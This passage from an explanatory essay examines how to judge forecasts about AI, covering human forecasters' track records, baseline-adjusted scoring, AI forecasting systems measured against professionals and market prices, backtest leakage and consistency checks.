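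Todd blames part of the error on uncertainty about the trend. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last, so Todd often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. A grader who uses a trend as the baseline must also choose between the two, but already knows which one continued.

Grading in October 2026 would also find too many underestimates even if the errors were evenly balanced, because many of the forecasts were for the end of the year and most of the quantities only go up. A forecast that was too low can be proved wrong as soon as events pass it, but one that was too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the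 leading companies was probably too high, as Todd says, but it couldn't yet be marked wrong. Early grading can't explain a miss as large as 32% against 94%, though.

Whether company leaders deserve praise for their forecasts depends on how much lateness one forgives. Todd says readers would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen. If a six-month promise takes eighteen months, events are moving at a third of the predicted pace, which is well below the figure for AI 2027.

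The AI Forecast Ledger gives a much worse impression, with one correct prediction among the five settled so far. Three of the four misses were by company leaders: Dario Amodei of Anthropic on AI writing 90% of code, Elon Musk on AI outsmarting every human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI on agents joining the workforce. But the site aims to log the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be the most extreme, so neither its 20% hit rate nor Todd's selection can represent everything these leaders predicted.

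### Sixty-nine predictions without a baseline

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions for the following year and grades all of them in the next edition. It chooses and grades its own questions, but it never edits the wording afterwards and it publishes a reason for every grade. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it marked 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses.

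The State of AI Report says that a coin flip is the wrong comparison, because most of its predictions concern events with low base rates. That is plausible, but it gives no figures. Here is what the expected-hits test shows under three assumptions, if partial hits count as misses and the predictions are independent:

| Assumed average baseline | Expected hits | Standard deviation | Chance of 33 or more by luck |
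|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9 | 2.5 | Practically zero |
| 30% | 20.7 | 3.8 | 0.14% |
| 50% | 34.5 | 4.2 | 68% |

If the predictions looked 10% likely when the authors made them, the record is extraordinary. At 30% it is still very good, and at 50% it shows no skill. The case for skill weakens above about 37%, where luck alone would produce 33 hits more than one time in twenty. People who write predictions for an annual report want them to be interesting but also want some to come true, so an average between 30% and 50% would not be surprising. Blind estimates of these baselines would be more useful than any further argument about the 13 partial hits.

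The same gap affects the comparison between subjects. In an analysis of the predictions up to 2024, industry predictions scored 75% with half credit and investment predictions 38%. The authors conclude that they are better at predicting what companies will build than which deals they will make. But a specific merger is unlikely to happen within twelve months, whoever predicts it, and the investment score is based on only four predictions.

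Some of the misses were predictions that came true late. In 2023 the authors predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, but it took longer. They count such predictions as misses, although a measure like AI 2027's pace would have given partial credit.

### A sceptic's record

Grading only optimists would show little about whether scepticism is a better guide. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu graded a writer who has argued for years that AI is a bubble and that the models have stopped improving. Luu had seen a mocking list of Zitron's failures on Reddit and wanted a fairer sample. Luu therefore asked ChatGPT to find Zitron's predictions without favouring hits or misses, then read the posts it linked to. This method is less open to bias than collecting failures by hand, but the list could still have over-represented predictions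 that became notorious. Luu was the only grader and used no baseline.

Luu found that almost all of Zitron's predictions that had resolved were wrong. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% in 2025. He also said Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should have lost his job over it, but Gemini reached 750 million users.

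Comparing these failed predictions with a baseline would change how we interpret them. Few informed people in 2024 expected Meta to decline, so the baseline might be 5%. Someone with real insight might have said 20%, and the decline would still not happen four times out of five, so a failed prediction of this kind is weak evidence of poor judgment. But Zitron didn't present his predictions as long shots. Against the 5% baseline, a failed forecast of 20% has a Brier gain of −0.04, compared with −0.81 for a failed forecast of 90%.

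Luu would translate some of Zitron's language as 99.9999% or more, though that is only one reader's interpretation. Under the log score, the penalty for a failed prediction is about 20 bits at 99.9999% and 3.3 bits at 90%. Under the Brier score, the penalties are 1.00 and 0.81, so Luu's verdict would hold on either reading.

Luu left out predictions that could hardly fail. One was that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, which the Reddit list had wrongly counted as a failed prediction of collapse. Luu excluded such predictions because a forecaster could hide any number of errors among near-certainties. Twenty failures at 90%, mixed with 980 trivial successes, would have an average Brier score of only 0.016. But deciding by hand which correct predictions are too trivial to count gives the grader a lot of freedom. Keeping them and adding up the gains over the baseline is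 safer. The trivial claims then add almost nothing to the total, and with baselines of 5% the twenty failures still lower it by about 16 points.

According to Luu, Zitron began to make fewer dated predictions after writing that attaching dates wasn't very useful. A scorer can detect this change from the share of his claims that can't be graded, but not from his hit rate.

### From the next few years to the next few decades

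Short-term accuracy would be more useful if it also helped us decide which long-term forecasts to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute tested part of this by comparing participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, and none were statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others, so giving them extra weight would hardly change the overall estimates.

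Forecasting skill could still be related to views on risk, because a score based on 38 questions, many of them easy, is a noisy measure of skill. Suppose the true correlation between skill and concern about risk is 0.3, but the correlation between skill and the score is only 0.5. The expected correlation in the data would then be 0.15, which would not be statistically significant about half the time in a sample of 169 people. The test can also show only whether good forecasters hold different views about 2100, not whose views are correct.

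The first reason to trust people with good near-term records is that forecasting skill exists and lasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the American intelligence tournament of 2011 to 2015, which tracked people's accuracy and identified forecasters who beat the baselines by a wide margin. It recommends tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, partly to find early signs of where the technology is heading. The records in this section come from people who forecast AI itself with numbers and dates, whereas Karnofsky had to argue from novelists.

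Near-term results can also be strong evidence against a particular view. Someone who thought in 2024 that models could not improve any further needs to explain the improvement over the next two years before the same claim about the 2030s is credible. In the tournament, the product of the experts' probabilities for the four AI results is about 65 times the product of the superforecasters'. If the four results had been independent, this would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI progress. But all four depended on the same general improvement in language models, so the evidence could be as weak as that from a single question, where the experts' probability was between two and four times the superforecasters'.

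The first argument against relying on these records is that they test a narrow range of predictions. *AIA Forecaster (2025)*, a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that superforecasting ability in one field does not necessarily transfer to another. Predicting next year's benchmark scores and predicting how governments will respond to superhuman AI may count as different fields, even though both are about AI.

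People who agree about the near future can also disagree about the longer term. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, who expects them fairly soon, with the researcher Ege Erdil, who has argued that they are several decades away. Their main disagreement is about how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards such machines, so even a perfect record of predicting those scores would not settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a similar point from the sceptical side in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They expect AI to change society gradually, but say that disappointment with one new model, GPT-5, is not a good reason to adopt their thesis.

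A forecaster may also have a good record because their temperament happened to suit the period. Open Philanthropy (2023) mentions an analysis of 64 AI questions from July 2021, which found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters were expecting progress too soon. Within a few years, they were clearly expecting it too late. Someone who always expects rapid progress would have looked a little rash in the first period and wise in the second, despite knowing no more than before.

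Splitting a long-range forecast into steps makes the two cases easier to reconcile. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the tournament's superforecasters gave advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. Suppose a superforecaster who agrees with that figure thinks advanced AI would then have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The combined risk is 1%. If a reader raises the 50% to 90% because of superforecasters' poor record on AI progress, the risk becomes 1.8%. An expert who gives 90% and 20% for the same two steps gets 18%. Nearly all of the remaining disagreement is about what advanced AI would do, and no question graded so far tests that directly.

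A near-term record should therefore have the most influence on how readers judge the parts of a forecast that resemble what it tested, such as how quickly models will improve over the next few years. It should have some influence on how they judge predictions of when advanced AI will arrive, and less the more distant the predicted date. Readers have to judge predictions about the consequences of advanced AI by the arguments for them, perhaps giving a little more trust to people who have shown they are careful with probabilities.

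The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one, because both groups thought it unlikely that he would.

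## AI systems as forecasters

A forecasting system is an AI model with tools for searching the web and combining several forecasts into one. As of late 2026, the best systems predict events a few months away about as well as the best people do. They can also give a probability for an event in 2040 within minutes and for a few dollars, but nobody can check those forecasts yet.

### Level with the professionals

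Metaculus runs contests between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems, which it calls bots. It combines each team's forecasts and scores each question as

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it).

A negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the average scores. The last column converts them into how much more probability the professionals gave to the actual outcome, as a geometric average:

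| Contest | Bots' score per question | Professionals' advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 12% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 19% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

The summer gap of 0.26 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the teams may not have been equally good, but the professionals' 20-point lead of mid-2025 has clearly gone. As individuals, the professionals still do slightly better, with four of the ten beating every bot. Only the best systems tied with the professionals, as a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

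The design of these contests rules out some kinds of easy credit. In the spring contest, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It also chose bots for the team by their results on questions that the professionals didn't answer, so luck on the shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team. However, both sets of questions covered the same months, so a bot that confidently predicted one big event, such as a war, could have been lucky on both.

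The Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with about fifty questions a season, gives similar but noisier results. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that people took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, but calls these "more like exhibition results" than a strict test. Earlier in the summer, one of Preseen's bots that had finished in the top ten in spring had dropped to 40th.

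The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, found no statistically significant difference between several AI systems and the superforecasters' median. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and about 0.15 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, which no AI had done before. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

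A tie doesn't show how good AI forecasters can become. Narayanan and Kapoor have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because most of the remaining error is unavoidable. The results so far are consistent with their prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten, two more years should settle the question.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* repeats the company's objection that the human scores date from 2024, and adds that the superforecasters then worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. *Not So Fast* also argues that some of the supposedly harder questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, can be answered with little more than a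 sports database.

These criticisms of ForecastBench are fair, but some of them don't apply to the Metaculus contests. The professionals there answer the same new questions as the bots, and in the spring they could see and discuss each other's forecasts. Good Judgment cited the professionals' large lead over the bots as evidence for human forecasters, but by the summer of 2026 that lead had almost disappeared.

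Its other evidence is a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market gave it a chance in the low 90s, and the cut happened. Against a baseline of 92%, their forecast gained 0.006 in Brier score and 0.12 bits in log score, so this was an easy prediction. If the cut hadn't happened, their log score would have been minus infinity.

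### Repeating the market price

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and the prompt includes the platform's price from ten days before forecasts are due. A system given a price of 4% can answer "4%" and will usually get an excellent Brier score without doing any forecasting of its own. Half of these questions have a price within five points of 0 or 100%. If the score instead measures improvement over the price, a system that copies the price gets zero.

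Dominus tested how many systems forecast better than the market price, using 423,396 forecasts on market questions that had resolved by August 2026. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price, and none scored significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests. Without the correction, two entries scored significantly better, but luck alone would produce about that many.

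This test slightly disadvantages the systems because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which reflects ten more days of news than the price in the prompt. A forecaster who repeated the price in the prompt would also have lost, by about 0.008 Brier points. Even so, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than that forecaster would have.

ForecastBench also runs its own simple models on the same questions with and without the market price. On the Brier Index, where always answering 50% scores about 50, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so nearly all of their apparent ability came from the price, and their own judgment made the forecasts slightly worse. More elaborate systems that search for evidence may be different, but outsiders can't tell because ForecastBench has no matching runs of those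 systems without the price.

A model's forecast can be close to the market price without being copied from it. Good Judgment points out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. But two good forecasters who read the same news will also tend to agree. The superforecasters saw prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

Only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017) beat the price before the correction. Dominus argues that these p-values need no correction, because other people had singled out both entries before the analysis. The argument works for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but it is weaker for Cassi's system, which attracted attention by leading the same leaderboard. Some of that system's advantage may still be luck.

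The remedy is to grade systems on how much they improve on the market price. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recommends this and notes that a test could then give every system the price openly.

### Tests on past events

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so developers also test systems on events that have already happened, a practice called backtesting. In long-range forecasting, a model that could forecast as if it were 2010 would produce a fifteen-year record in an afternoon, but information about the outcomes can leak to the model in several ways.

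When a test uses only questions that have already resolved, a question's inclusion can reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a system that knows it is being tested in 2025 can work out that the answer is no. Similarly, "Will Sudan have a civil war before 2036?" can appear in a test today only if the answer is already yes. They found this flaw in at least 3.8% of one published question set and 10% of another. The problem gets worse with longer deadlines, since more of the questions will have resolved early or not at all.

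Questions that developers write from news reports after the event have a different problem, because news covers what happened more than what didn't. One set asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. On one such set, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right by using shortcuts in them.

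Search tools also leak later information. People edit web pages without updating their dates, and today's search engines rank old pages using what people have learned since. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages dated before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently, although few people outside China had heard of it then.

Leakage from the model's own memory is the hardest kind to measure. A common check is to compare the model's scores on questions from before and after its training data ended. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can indicate leakage where there is none. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised any answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the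 earlier questions, by up to 0.061 Brier points relative to the crowd, because models legitimately know more about the period close to the end of their training.

Zhang and Stadie prove that a tester can never distinguish this legitimate knowledge from leaked answers using scores alone. The tester needs other evidence, such as a sudden change in accuracy exactly where the training data ends, or a comparison with a second model that can't have seen the outcomes. In an earlier study by Li and colleagues, models did much better on questions they might have seen. Some of that gap may have come from legitimate knowledge, although the study also compared two models on the same questions, which is closer to what Zhang and Stadie recommend.

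Even a faint memory of the outcome can greatly improve a score. Suppose it moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way from the model's honest forecast to the outcome. The remaining error is (1 − *w*) times the original, so the Brier score falls to (1 − *w*)² times its honest value. With *w* at one half, the model gets 75% of the benefit of knowing the answer outright. Here is what that does to two events that happened:

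| Honest forecast | Forecast with half the answer leaked | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | Falls from 0.81 to 0.20 |
| 95% | 97.5% | Falls from 0.0025 to 0.0006 |

Leakage therefore helps most with surprising events, and can easily pass for a talent for bold predictions.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes splitting a model's explanation into separate claims, dating each one, and basing the forecast only on claims that pass the date check. This should catch explicit references to later events, but it may miss cases where a model's knowledge of the outcome influences which of the permitted facts it mentions.

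### From months to decades

The questions in Metaculus's spring contest all resolved between January and May 2026. ForecastBench puts a system on its main leaderboard 50 days after submission. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that the questions resolved so far tend to have short horizons and plenty of data, while the longer-range ones are still pending. No one seems to have measured yet how quickly the best systems lose accuracy as the horizon lengthens. For ten-year forecasts, no one can measure this before the mid-2030s except by backtesting.

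Good short-range scores can hide errors that matter a great deal over decades. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening each year and a system thinks it is 1%:

| Horizon | System says | Right answer | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.25% | 0.5% | 0.000006 |
| 20 years | 18% | 33% | 0.02 |

The penalty is more than 3,000 times larger at 20 years than at three months. Even with a thousand independent three-month questions of this kind, the error would be hard to detect. About five events would occur where the system expected two or three, and if the system were right, five or more would still occur by chance 11% of the time.

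Agreement between systems is also weak evidence that a forecast is right. Astral Codex Ten asked for the chance that Americans will get half as many colds and other respiratory infections by 2040. The forecasts were 7% from FutureSearch's system, 8.8% from Preseen's and 5 to 10% from a human superforecaster. Their agreement shows that the answer is a reasonable summary of current opinion, which would make it a useful baseline for anyone who predicts otherwise. But all three could be wrong for the same reason. FutureSearch's forecast depends on how fast AI develops, since its explanation describes the goal as extremely difficult "without transformative AI acceleration".

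*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), which draws on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, lists AI progress as one of three areas where AI forecasters are weak or untested. Alexander accepts that AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. But in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did so in September. One miss at 5% proves little, but it fits the pattern of underestimates in other forecasts of AI. Superforecasters seem to have underestimated AI forecasting systems too. In a survey published in February 2026, their median date for AI beating the human score on ForecastBench was 2028, but several systems had matched that score by July 2026.

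About a year earlier, the institute also tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The institute is working on a new test.

The third is causal questions, such as whether the Democrats' victory would *make* a crash more likely. A bad economy could cause both the victory and the crash, so a correct conditional forecast might still be a poor guide to voting. In the real world, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. The same method could test long-range forecasts, since a game covers centuries in a few hours, although its rules are fixed, unlike those of history.

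Most long-range questions that matter to governments are conditional or causal, and nearly all of them depend on AI progress. AI systems have matched people on ordinary questions, which are therefore the least like the questions people would want a forecast of 2040 to answer.

### What would justify trust

To justify trust in its ten-year forecasts, an AI system would need a dated record of them, saved with the resolution rules and baselines before the outcomes were known. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is a good start. It publishes forecasts by three AI systems next to those of experts and the Metaculus community, and readers can sort them by horizon and see which have resolved.

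The superforecasters' results on ForecastBench give a rough idea of how many forecasts such a record would need. They beat the market by 0.017 Brier points on 57 questions, and the margin of error implies that this advantage varied by about 0.065 from question to question. A system with the same true advantage would need about 110 independent questions to have an 80% chance of showing it. It would probably need more if the questions were long-range, because their outcomes are less certain.

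Independent questions are harder to get than a large number of questions. Over ten years, a single war or a surge in AI could decide hundreds of them. If the gains on different questions have an average correlation of 0.02, any number of questions is worth at most 50 independent ones. Adding questions can therefore never make a record from a single starting year long enough, so testers need forecasts from several starting years. Paleka and colleagues recommend the same for backtests, because a system that bets everything on one election result has an even chance of scoring very well.

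An AI system will be obsolete by the time it has a complete ten-year record. A buyer in 2036 would see the results of a 2026 model, which are evidence about its successors only to the extent that they work the same way. A more practical record would report the system's gain over the baseline separately at one month, six months, one year and two years. If the gain shrinks slowly over longer horizons, buyers have some reason to trust forecasts for three or four years ahead. If it has vanished by two years, the system's forecasts for 2040 deserve no more weight than the baseline's.

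Models trained only on old text could provide tests over longer periods now, since a model whose data ends in 2013 can make real ten-year forecasts for 2023. But these models are so weak that their failures wouldn't show that current systems would fail too.

### Consistency checks

A tester can also look for contradictions between a system's forecasts, which requires no outcomes at all. Forecasts of related events have to obey certain rules:

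| Related forecasts | Rule |
|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | The probabilities add up to 100% |
| An early and a late deadline | "By 2035" can't be more likely than "by 2045" |
| A plain claim and a detailed one | Added detail can't make a claim more likely |
| A condition and its result | P(both) = P(condition) × P(result if the condition is met) |

If a system's forecasts break one of these rules, at least one of them must be wrong. Suppose a system gives a technology a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 20% chance of arriving by 2045. Changing both forecasts to 25% would improve its total Brier score by 0.105 if the technology arrives between the two dates and by 0.005 otherwise. A tester can know this in 2026, before either date. Paleka and colleagues, citing their own earlier work on such checks, report that language models are not very consistent.

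The last rule is especially useful because it applies to conditional forecasts. The tester should ask for the three probabilities in separate sessions, so the system can't adjust one to fit the others.

A system's revisions to its forecasts provide another check within a year or two. If the system uses the available evidence well, its revisions should average close to zero across many unrelated questions. If its probabilities for 2036 keep rising across those questions, the early ones were probably too low.

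Passing these checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. A system that answers "50%" to every question passes the first three, and one that repeats a consistent set of market prices passes them all.
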